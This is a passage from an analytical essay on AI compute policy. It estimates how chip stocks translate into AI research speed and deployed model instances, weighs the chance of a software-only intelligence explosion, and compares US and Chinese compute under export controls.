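Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how much the labs increased compute per researcher in response.

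The labs responded strongly, which gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. At that value, researchers and compute would be good substitutes, and a lab with few chips but plenty of AI researchers could make up for much of its disadvantage.

When Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest training runs, the estimated elasticity fell to about zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra compute.

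The answer depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large runs. Labs rely on such predictions, which they make by training a series of small models and extrapolating the trend. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains were scale-dependent, which suggests that small experiments can miss the most valuable improvements. I expect the answer to lie between the two estimates.

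 Four labs and ten years are also a small sample, and in none of those years did AI do much of the research.

METR's assessment provides a weak check. Cotra infers that algorithmic progress sped up by 2.5 to 3 times. This lies between the earlier results for a twelvefold rise in labour, which were 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.5 times at an elasticity of 1. That counts against an elasticity near zero, unless research compute also rose well above its usual path, as Tadepalli believes it did.

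### A software-only intelligence explosion

If AI could do all of AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then find still better algorithms. A software-only intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this loop with no increase in chips. If such an explosion is possible, a fixed stock of chips limits progress much less than it seems to.

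Whether the loop runs away depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Davidson describes the usual way to estimate this, with a parameter called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

If r is 1, doubling the research input doubles efficiency. The same chips can then do twice as much AI research, which doubles efficiency again, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes about 20% less time than the one before if r is 1.5, and about 35% more if r is 0.7. Davidson's illustrative curves for r above 1 rise steeply within five to eight months of full automation, while growth tapers off in those for r below 1.

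This simple version assumes that research depends only on labour. If progress also depends on a fixed amount of experiment compute, then with Greenblatt's exponents r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating. The threshold would be lower if better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments. If researchers and compute are complements, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, and progress can't accelerate forever, whatever the value of r. Research could still speed up several-fold before reaching that limit.

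Another reason to doubt the estimate of r is that some algorithms save more compute as training runs grow. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from extra compute, so the estimate is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In Davidson's invented example, the correction reduces a year's efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these numbers, so r falls by about a quarter. This can matter a lot if r is close to 1, the threshold for an explosion. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which rules out an explosion even in the simple model. Only the companies have the data to calculate the correction.

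*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a test called InnovationEval, which suggest that AI can't yet automate AI research. These results are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them.

### What automated research does to a compute gap

One view is that automated research would keep a shortage of chips from limiting a country's AI progress. The country would need fewer outstanding human researchers, and every efficiency gain would reduce the chips it needs for a given capability. If a software-only explosion is possible, the country might eventually have one with the chips it already owns.

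The opposite view is that automation would turn a lead in chips into a lead in research, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. OpenAI's researchers already use coding agents, and that use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so either the growth will slow or the agents will start to compete with experiments for chips.

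Under Greenblatt's formula, the advantage of having more compute could grow once AI does the research. If two labs have equally good human researchers and one has ten times the compute, that lab does research about 2.8 times as fast. If AI does all the work and both labs have the same model, the lab with more chips can run ten times as many experiments and has ten times the labour. Its research would be ten times as fast if the work could be divided perfectly, but the actual gain would be smaller because some steps have to wait for others and parallel teams duplicate work.

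Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, allows for this. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research something like 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The implied exponent is ln 1.9/ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so the speed of research rises roughly with the square root of compute. Other assumptions give these results for the same 3.5-fold advantage:

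| Assumption | Speed of research relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| Only experiments scale with compute, elasticity 0.5, equal weights | 1.6 times |
| Only experiments scale with compute, Greenblatt's formula | 1.8 times |
| Parrack's estimate | 1.9 times |
| Only experiments scale with compute, elasticity 2, equal weights | 2.1 times |
| AI does all the research and the work divides perfectly | 3.5 times |

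Parrack's figure is therefore reasonable for labs that still depend on human researchers. It may be too low for fully automated research, unless dividing up the work is very inefficient.

A leader whose research is 1.9 times as fast may find that its lead stops growing, because it also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If r is 1 and the leader always puts in 1.9 times as much research effort as the follower, its algorithms end up 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's and stay there. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that is a lead of a little over four months, not counting anything the follower copies.

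The lead matters much more if there is a software-only explosion. Suppose the leader's explosion takes six months from full automation. A follower that starts at the same time with the same model, but does research 1/1.9 as fast, would need about 11 months. The follower would still reach the same point with its own chips, but for five months it would face a rival whose AI was improving extremely fast.

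So automating AI research would make a follower's position relative to the leader depend less on human talent and more on chips. It would also let the follower reach any fixed level of capability with fewer chips. Denying it chips would mostly affect when it reached that level.

These comparisons assume both sides have the same model. If an American lab keeps its best model for AI research to itself, a Chinese lab has to build its own, and the gap in research speed could be larger than the gap in chips alone would produce. Theft would narrow the gap. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

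## How many AI instances a stock of chips can run

A lab that has a model, whether it trained, copied or stole it, still needs chips to run it. A simple formula gives the number of instances it can run at once:

instances = (chips × speed × utilisation) / (operations per token × tokens per second)

A chip's speed is the most FLOP it can do in a second, and its utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

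Suppose a lab has a million chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, and gets 10% utilisation. Together the chips do 10^20 useful FLOP a second. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an instance that generates 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 FLOP a second. The lab can therefore run 10^20 / 10^13, or ten million, instances at once.

If each task then takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can do only as much work as 100,000 of the original instances did. Whether the lab puts 100 instances on each task or lets one instance work 100 times as long, it completes 1% as many tasks.

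A million chips is a realistic number for one company. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them for inference.

### Why memory often runs out first

The formula counts only arithmetic, but to write a token, a chip also has to move the model's weights from memory to its processors. With 16-bit numbers, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. The processors in Nvidia's H200 could do the arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens a second. But the chip can move only 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, which limits it to 34 tokens a second for a single user, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

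Labs get around this by serving many users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. But each conversation has its own cache of numbers about earlier tokens, which DeepSeek's latent attention compresses, and the chip has to store and read every cache separately. *BOOST* (2026) puts the weights of DeepSeek's R1 at 670 gigabytes and the cache for a user with 32,000 tokens of context at about 1 gigabyte. With 670 such users, the caches take up about as much memory as the weights.

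Mixture of experts makes the mismatch worse, because it cuts the arithmetic for each token but still needs all the parameters in memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) says that reasoning and long contexts also increase the need for memory, while the arithmetic speed of chips has grown faster than their memory bandwidth (how fast they can move data). From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

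Sometimes the limit is arithmetic rather than memory. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so reading prompts mostly takes arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. Arithmetic became the limit above about 870 simultaneous users. *LIMINAL* (2025) also found that DeepSeek-V3 is limited by arithmetic when it serves many users with short contexts.

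Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million or so Blackwell chips could have written at the end of 2025 if they had all run this model. Dividing by 50 tokens a second gives a number of instances:

| Prompt length, with 1,000-token answers | Tokens written per second | Instances at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120 million |
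| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 million |

Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so the simple formula gives about 1.3 billion instances at 10% utilisation. This overestimates the number by a factor of 3 for short prompts and 130 for the longest ones. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens and can run to several hundred thousand, so the formula is least reliable for the work that matters most to the argument about AGI.

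### What this means for the H20

Nvidia gave the H20 less processing power than the H100 but more memory. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, compares the two:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |

A million H20s match about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic but 1.2 million in bandwidth. Before mass production began, SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is close to the difference in bandwidth. A compute gap measured in FLOP can therefore be much larger than the gap in how many instances each side can run.

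Even the H20 has unused arithmetic capacity when it generates tokens. Liu calculates that 16 of them running a DeepSeek model for 64 users would use only about 12% of their arithmetic capacity while using 80% of their bandwidth. Memory capacity separately limits the number of users. If every chip keeps a copy of every user's cache, the 16 chips can serve about 70 users with 8,000 tokens of context each. If each chip keeps only its own users' caches, they can serve about 644, but a lone user then gets answers less than half as fast. These are calculated upper limits that Liu has not yet tested against measurements.

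The H20 is much worse at reading prompts. Somala notes in *Ban the H20* that latent attention shrinks the cache by more than 90%. This makes arithmetic the main limit for short and medium contexts, which favours chips like the H100. Memory still limits long contexts. But prompts and answers can run on different chips, and Ma and Patterson say that they often run on different servers. A Chinese company could read prompts on its H800s and write answers on its H20s.

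*The H20 Problem*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank IFP, warned of pending exports to China of more than 1.3 million H20 chips. Chinese chipmakers would struggle to replace them because, according to Epoch AI, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the near-term limit on Huawei's production. Restrictions on memory are therefore a more direct limit on the number of AI instances China can run than caps on a chip's arithmetic performance.

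### Counting from the training cluster

Early estimates assumed that a lab would run its new model on the chips used to train it. Amodei wrote in 2024 that this would allow "millions" of copies.

The number of instances of a model that a cluster can run can be estimated from the model's training tokens and training time, without knowing its parameter count. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the same model. If a cluster trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, it can therefore generate about 3D/T tokens a second at the same utilisation. If each instance generates r tokens a second, the cluster can run about 3D/(T × r) instances. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about two months, so the roughly 2,000 chips it used could run about 177,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each.

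One objection is that utilisation differs between training and inference. Somala puts it at 30–50% in training but about 10% when a model is generating text, which would reduce V3's 177,000 instances to between 35,000 and 59,000. Long contexts would reduce the number further.

Another objection is that the training cluster is the wrong stock of chips to count. A lab has other chips and can rent more, and a company whose AI did valuable work could outbid almost anyone for them. Anthropic's small training runs make the method look even less suitable, since the number of chips needed for one run is a poor guide to how many the company has.

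### Inference scaling

Inference scaling means using more compute on a task to get a better answer. A model might reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. For example, OpenAI let o3 use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that AGI would have less impact at first if labs reached it by scaling up inference. If a lab reaches a given capability by using 100 times as much inference compute instead of training a better model, it can use the new system for only 1% as many tasks on the first day.

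The first human-level systems would also cost more to use. Each tenfold increase in inference compute could raise the price up to tenfold, so these systems might at first be more expensive than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them, and governments could see demonstrations, before they had much effect on the world. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model.

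In October 2025 the research organisation GovAI published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which adds that the lab could instead have the same number of copies, each working 100 times more slowly. Amodei had expected AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but a system that relied on inference scaling might be slower than a person. Ord also weakens the claim about theft, saying that inference scaling reduces the value of stolen weights only "somewhat". Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon, for example, might need high performance on just a few tasks and could afford the extra compute.

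The argument depends on how the lab reached its level of capability. If pretraining improves, as it did quickly in 2026, the same chips may be able to run many more copies at that level. Inference scaling reduces the number of copies only to the extent that labs use it in place of better training.

### Where the returns flatten

Forethought's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so 100 times the inference compute is worth about 25 times the pretraining compute. Ord notes that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

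Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar exchange rate between training and inference in benchmark data. To score 70% on the science questions in GPQA, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla, however, gives the increase in inference for a tenfold cut in training as 1.4 factors of ten, or about 25 times. The actual increase in compute may be smaller than either figure, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

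So a lab that can't afford a large training run can make up some of the difference by using more inference on each task, but it can then do fewer tasks at once. More inference also helps only up to a point. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

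Long tasks show the same pattern in dollars. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to divide the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length. For o3, this came to $40 an hour at its most economical and $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13 between the same two points. A human engineer cost $120 an hour.

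The figures for o3 may be several times too high, because METR estimated its price from o1's. The method probably inflates all the hourly costs as well, because it uses the spending limit for each task. That limit has to be high enough for the most expensive successes, and most tasks cost less. The flattening is better established than the dollar amounts.

### The cost of running a frontier model

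In May 2026 OpenAI charged about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, and Moonshot charged $4 for Kimi K2.6, according to Epoch AI. At those prices, an instance generating 50 tokens a second costs $5.40 an hour with GPT-5.5 and $0.72 with Kimi K2.6, excluding the cost of processing prompts.

Prompts add a lot to the cost of agents. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which Epoch AI estimates would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 and the accompanying prompts. An instance running all day at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million output tokens, so it would cost about $260 a day, or $11 an hour. The computing costs less, since prices include a profit margin.

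The cost of a fixed level of performance falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of getting a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 with a different weighting that leaves out an outlier. An earlier Epoch AI study, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, found that the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50.

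If costs fell by a factor of 27 to 73 a year, a system that was 100 times too expensive to be useful would become affordable in 13 to 17 months. If they fell by a factor of 9 a year, it would take about 25 months. The period of expensive AGI that Ord describes could therefore be short, though a year or two may still matter to a government counting on a lead of about that length.

Much of the estimated fall comes from smaller models matching older, larger ones, so it doesn't mean that a lab can run 73 times as many copies of the same model each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. It expects this gap to push up the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

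### What an instance is worth in human labour

Converting instances into workers requires an estimate of how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI used two methods. One starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and combined the two methods to get 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

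An older method compares the computing power of chips with that of the human brain, which one estimate puts at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Epoch AI calculates by this method that OpenAI had enough chips for the equivalent of only about 100,000 human workers.

The ten million instances in the first example would write about 43 trillion tokens a day, so they would be worth:

| What counts as one worker | Workers |
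|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (speed of human thought) | 180 million |
| 800,000 tokens a day (METR tasks, low token use) | 54 million |
| 8 million tokens a day (METR tasks, high token use) | 5.4 million |
| 10^15 FLOP a second (the brain) | 100,000 |

The first three rows fall by a factor of 100 if each task takes 100 times as many tokens.

"AI workers" would be an imprecise unit even if everyone agreed on the number of tokens per worker. The value of a token depends on the task, and GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through. Models also can't do some tasks, however much inference they use. Seven million digital workers can't do seven million jobs if each job includes a few such tasks, and people may have to check the rest of the work. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may add less than a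 thousand different people would.

The unit matters less when comparing countries. If both run the same model on the same tasks, the conversion to human labour cancels out, and the ratio depends on their chips, their memory and how efficiently they use them. Somala argues that efficiency could outweigh hardware, because a country with a fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. That 30-fold advantage is close to Somala's estimate of the gap in running costs between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, but China can't count on keeping it now that American companies have adopted DeepSeek's methods.

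## Whether running more AI matters more than training it first

If two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more of them. Some people therefore argue that training the first AGI matters less than being able to run it on a large scale. Their argument has four premises:

1. Soon after one country has AGI, its rivals have models of similar ability, because they follow quickly, copy or steal.
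2. What a country gains from AGI then depends on how many instances it runs.
3. That number depends on its compute.
4. The gap in compute lasts.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made an early version of this argument. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, which was too optimistic about China, but argued that this would matter less than people feared. China could train a competitive model but would struggle to run it across a whole economy. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many "virtual employees".

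In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Stanford researchers Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues propose that countries measure their strength in AI by how much intelligence they deploy rather than by who trains the biggest model.

### Nine to one and seventeen to one

Parrack gives the strongest version of the claim, as part of an argument that the United States has room to slow down its AI research. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1. At that ratio, even if the two countries' models stayed roughly equal, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China used all its instances to attack, the United States could put three defenders against each attacker and still have two thirds of its instances left for other work.

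Parrack considers a ratio of nine "something of a floor", because it could rise to 17. For example, China might have 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. If each uses 0.5 units for research, China has 0.5 left for running models and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

The ratio rises because China runs half as many instances as it could, while the number of American instances falls slightly. This ratio holds if American labs together use only as much compute for research as China does. If three labs each used that much, the total would be 1.5 units and the ratio would be 15 to 1.

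A more serious problem is that 0.5 units is less than 6% of American compute. That might be enough for a country that only wanted to keep pace with China's research, but American labs now use far more on research. In the illustrative company that Larsen and Dean describe, 64% of compute goes to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers. If the whole United States divided its compute this way and China split its own evenly, the United States would have 1.7 units for deployment and China would have 0.5. That ratio is 3.4 to 1, so nine isn't really a floor. The United States could move chips from research to deployment in an emergency, but this would slow its research somewhat.

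Other estimates of the compute ratio range from about 5 to 11:

- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1.
- RAND's text says roughly 10 to 1, but the shares in its chart, 77% and 12%, give 6.4 to 1.
- Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, says roughly 7 to 1.
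- Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says 10 to 1.
- Anthropic cites a study that expects about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls.

The argument would still hold at a ratio of 5 to 1. It depends more on whether an advantage in chips produces a similar advantage in useful work.

### Whether rivals end up with similar models

Wang puts Chinese labs six to nine months behind American ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar gap. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores 162. The first American model to pass that score, GPT-5.5 Pro, did so on 23 April.

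The gap may stay small because it would be hard to stop labs from learning each other's methods. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says a government could try by moving researchers to a military base and taking away their phones, but many of them would quit.

The first premise is already close to true for most countries, since they can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy the AI available to them, not by failing to build their own. But it warns that developers may withhold future frontier models.

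Two models six months apart are "similar" only if progress after AGI is gradual. In a software-only explosion, the leader could have a different kind of system before the follower's explosion has properly started. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, so on that view the first premise fails when the stakes are highest.

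Anthropic also thinks model intelligence matters most, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had an equivalent. Even a few months of sole access would have been valuable, no matter how many instances the United States could run later.

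### How training and inference trade off

Training a better model and running more copies of a model are partly substitutes, because a lab can often get the same result from a better model or from more work by a weaker one. In a simple model of this tradeoff, Epoch AI assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much output, and that a lab can cut its training compute by a factor of x and keep its output the same by multiplying its inference compute by x^c. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty.

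Call training compute T and inference compute I. If a lab cuts its training compute from T to a single unit, it needs I × T^c of inference compute to keep its output unchanged. By the first assumption, the output of that one-unit model is proportional to its inference compute. So

output ∝ I × T^c.

Suppose a lab spends 10^26 FLOP on training and 10^26 on inference, and c is 1. Doubling inference doubles its output, and doubling training as well doubles it again. The lab gets four times the output from twice the compute, which economists call increasing returns to scale. A company can't get this from human workers, because it has to train each of them separately, whereas it can train a model once and copy it.

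The formula also shows why it is hard to say whether training or inference matters more: the more uneven the split between them, the more it helps to add to whichever has less. If c is 1 and a lab has 10 units to divide, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while putting nine units into either one and the remaining unit into the other gives 9 × 1 = 9.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes the same point by comparing total compute. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get the same performance by using 10 on each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. The best split changes only moderately if the tradeoff between training and inference is different. For example, if ten times the training compute cut inference compute a hundredfold, the lab should put two thirds of its compute into training.

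*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the compute used for repeated attempts at a problem as well as for training, which strengthens the case for small models trained on a lot of data. The same chips can run more instances of a smaller model, so the extra training in effect increases the number of instances that can be run.

Applying the formula to two countries shows how much the argument depends on copying. In the table, the United States again has 9 units and China has 1. The calculation assumes that c is 1 and that each country acts as a single lab and splits its compute evenly, except where noted.

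| Situation | American output | Chinese output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country trains its own model | 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 81 to 1 |
| China copies the American model but keeps half its compute for training | 20.25 | 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 | 9 to 1 |
| China copies the model and uses all its compute to run it | 20.25 | 1 × 4.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Both countries use all their compute to run the American model | 9 × 4.5 = 40.5 | 4.5 | 9 to 1 |

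The ratio of 81 to 1 is not a forecast, because no American lab has half the country's compute and Anthropic's training runs in 2026 were far smaller than its resources allowed. If the relevant training advantage is Parrack's estimate of 3.5 to 1 between leading labs, that ratio falls to about 32 to 1. More compute ordinarily gives a lab both a better model and more instances of it. Copying the model removes the first advantage and leaves the second, so the claim that instances matter more than training assumes that copying works.

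### How many weaker instances equal a better one

Epoch AI's formula allows a rough comparison between having a better model and running more instances. In Ho and colleagues' figures, the best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and multiplying training compute by e adds 0.168 points. Matching a year of frontier progress with an unchanged recipe would therefore take about 26 times as much training compute (e^(0.55/0.168)). If c is 1, a model that is a year ahead is worth about 26 times as many instances. By the same calculation, nine times as many instances are worth a model lead of about eight months.

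The eight-month estimate falls to six months with a compute ratio of 5 to 1 and rises to nine with 11 to 1. It falls to between five and six months under Forethought's exchange rate, in which ten times the inference is worth only about five times the training. The estimate also falls if progress is faster. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and at that pace nine times as many instances would be worth only about four months.

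These numbers are rough, but they are close to the actual lag between the two countries' models. Neither advantage is obviously larger. The United States currently has both, so the comparison matters mainly if the United States slows down or China pulls ahead. If China led by six months, the United States' extra instances might keep it roughly level, but they would not make up for a two-year lead.

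The formula also doesn't hold for some tasks. If a weaker model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, nine independent attempts raise the chance to about 9%, still far below the 50% chance that a stronger model might have in one attempt. If the weaker model has no chance, extra copies don't help. Kimi K3 never took full control of its target in 41 hacking tests, and running nine copies might not have changed that.

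The lab also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Using a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the task is easy enough and the lab has a good way of judging answers. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

According to Epoch AI's figures, repeated attempts can make up for as much as a thousandfold cut in training compute when answers are easy to check, as with a program that a computer can test. This takes about a million times as much inference. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can make up for only about a tenfold cut. Running more AI can therefore replace training more effectively in programming than in, say, military strategy, where a bad plan may look just as convincing as a good one.

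The second premise is strongest for the many jobs that both countries' models can easily do. An AI that handles customs forms or plans deliveries doesn't need to be the best in the world, and a country gets more out of it by running more copies.

### When nine times the workers do less than nine times the work

Even with identical models, nine times as many instances won't produce nine times as much if some of the work doesn't speed up with more instances. Suppose half the time in a project goes to thinking and half to building and testing, and that nine times as many instances speed up only the thinking, by nine times. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/9 = 0.56 of the original time, so it is 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited instances would only double the speed. If thinking takes 90% of the time, nine times as many instances make the project five times as fast.

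Drug development has this problem because patients in a clinical trial take the same time to recover however many AI researchers there are. Anything that needs a new factory or a permit has it too. AI research needs no factories, but AI Futures Project finds a limit there as well. In its model, a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25-fold because they run short of compute for experiments. If returns diminished at a constant rate, nine times as many researchers would speed it up about 2.8-fold.

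A country with spare AI instances could start more projects instead of trying to finish each one faster. This works until it runs out of laboratories, machines and people to supervise the work. The country with more instances would probably hit those limits first, so the gap in output would be smaller than the gap in instances.

China may also have an advantage in physical production. Astral Codex Ten divides the AI race into compute, models and applications. China's manufacturing and infrastructure make it strongest in applications, which might eventually include factories and weapons. If American AI instances design robots faster than American factories can build them, some of those instances are wasted, so China could build more robots with fewer instances.

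Armed forces face a similar problem. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage comes to depend more on faster deployment, operational data and integration with command systems. An army gains little from having more AI if it doesn't trust that AI or hasn't connected it to its other systems. Anthropic likewise accepts that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster.

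These objections limit how far the 9-to-1 ratio translates into power, but they aren't reasons to train first, because a better model would depend on the same factories and generals. It might find a way round a bottleneck that more copies of a weaker model would miss, such as an experiment that needs fewer patients, but it would still have to wait for the results.

### Attack, defence and concentration

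Parrack pictures several defenders for every attacker. This requires the defenders to be in the right place, but an attacker can choose its target. Suppose the United States spreads its 9 units evenly over 1,000 systems and China uses its 1 unit against one of them. The attacking instances then outnumber the defending ones on that system by about 111 to 1.

But a software defender that finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used program once can protect everyone who installs the update, so it doesn't always need to run instances at every site. Anthropic reports that Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The defender does need access to a good enough model before the attacker has one, which again makes training first valuable.

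A biological attack is harder to defend against in this way. A small group might need only a few instances of a capable model to help design a pathogen, whereas defenders would have to detect the outbreak, then produce and distribute a vaccine. Extra instances could help design the vaccine, but most of the delay would come from testing and manufacturing it. For attacks like this, the compute ratio between two countries is a poor guide to which one is safe.

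A state with few chips can also put most of them on whatever it considers decisive. If China devoted half of its compute to one military problem, the United States could match it with less than 6% of its own, but American chips belong to private companies that already use them for research and paying customers. AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15% of the world's advanced compute and didn't use all of it for AI. In its scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into a single national project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. The American project would then have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the United States as a whole has five times as much as China.

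China wouldn't need an enormous number of chips for this. RAND reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a front company, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million H100s. In the previous section's example, about that much computing power could run ten million instances, or do the work of 100,000 if each task took 100 times as much inference. A cyber operation or a weapons design project might not benefit from many more.

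The United States could also concentrate its compute, and would then have far more than China. It would need either the companies' agreement or the power to take over their chips, and the time this took could matter in a crisis. Because compute can be concentrated, the ratio of the two countries' total compute is a weaker guide to who would win any one contest. But concentration doesn't help China run AI throughout its economy, since factories and hospitals can't use the chips it moves to a military project.

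### Chips and power for inference

Forethought points out that a company can spread inference over many sites much more easily than training. Inference can also run on older chips, chips with slow links and a mixture of makes. Chinese companies can make, buy or rent such chips more easily than they can assemble a large training cluster. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Getting that many chips to train one model together is a hard engineering problem, but running them in separate groups, each serving its own users, is much easier.

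The ratio of instances may therefore be lower than the ratio of FLOP, especially if H20s make up a large part of China's stock.

However, the total number of chips matters more for inference than for training. Ten thousand smuggled H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than eight months at the speed assumed earlier, but they would add only 1% to a stock equivalent to a million H100s. RAND concludes that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. Once a country has enough chips to train a frontier model, each additional chip still lets it run more instances. Export controls that let some chips through can therefore greatly reduce the number of instances even if they fail to stop a training run.

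In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Chris Miller suggested that if export controls aim to limit the infrastructure for running models, the case for them becomes more about a country's productivity and less about particular military uses. Lennart Heim replied that the reasoning behind the controls had been changing for some time, and that discussions of the 2022 controls had hardly mentioned frontier AI.

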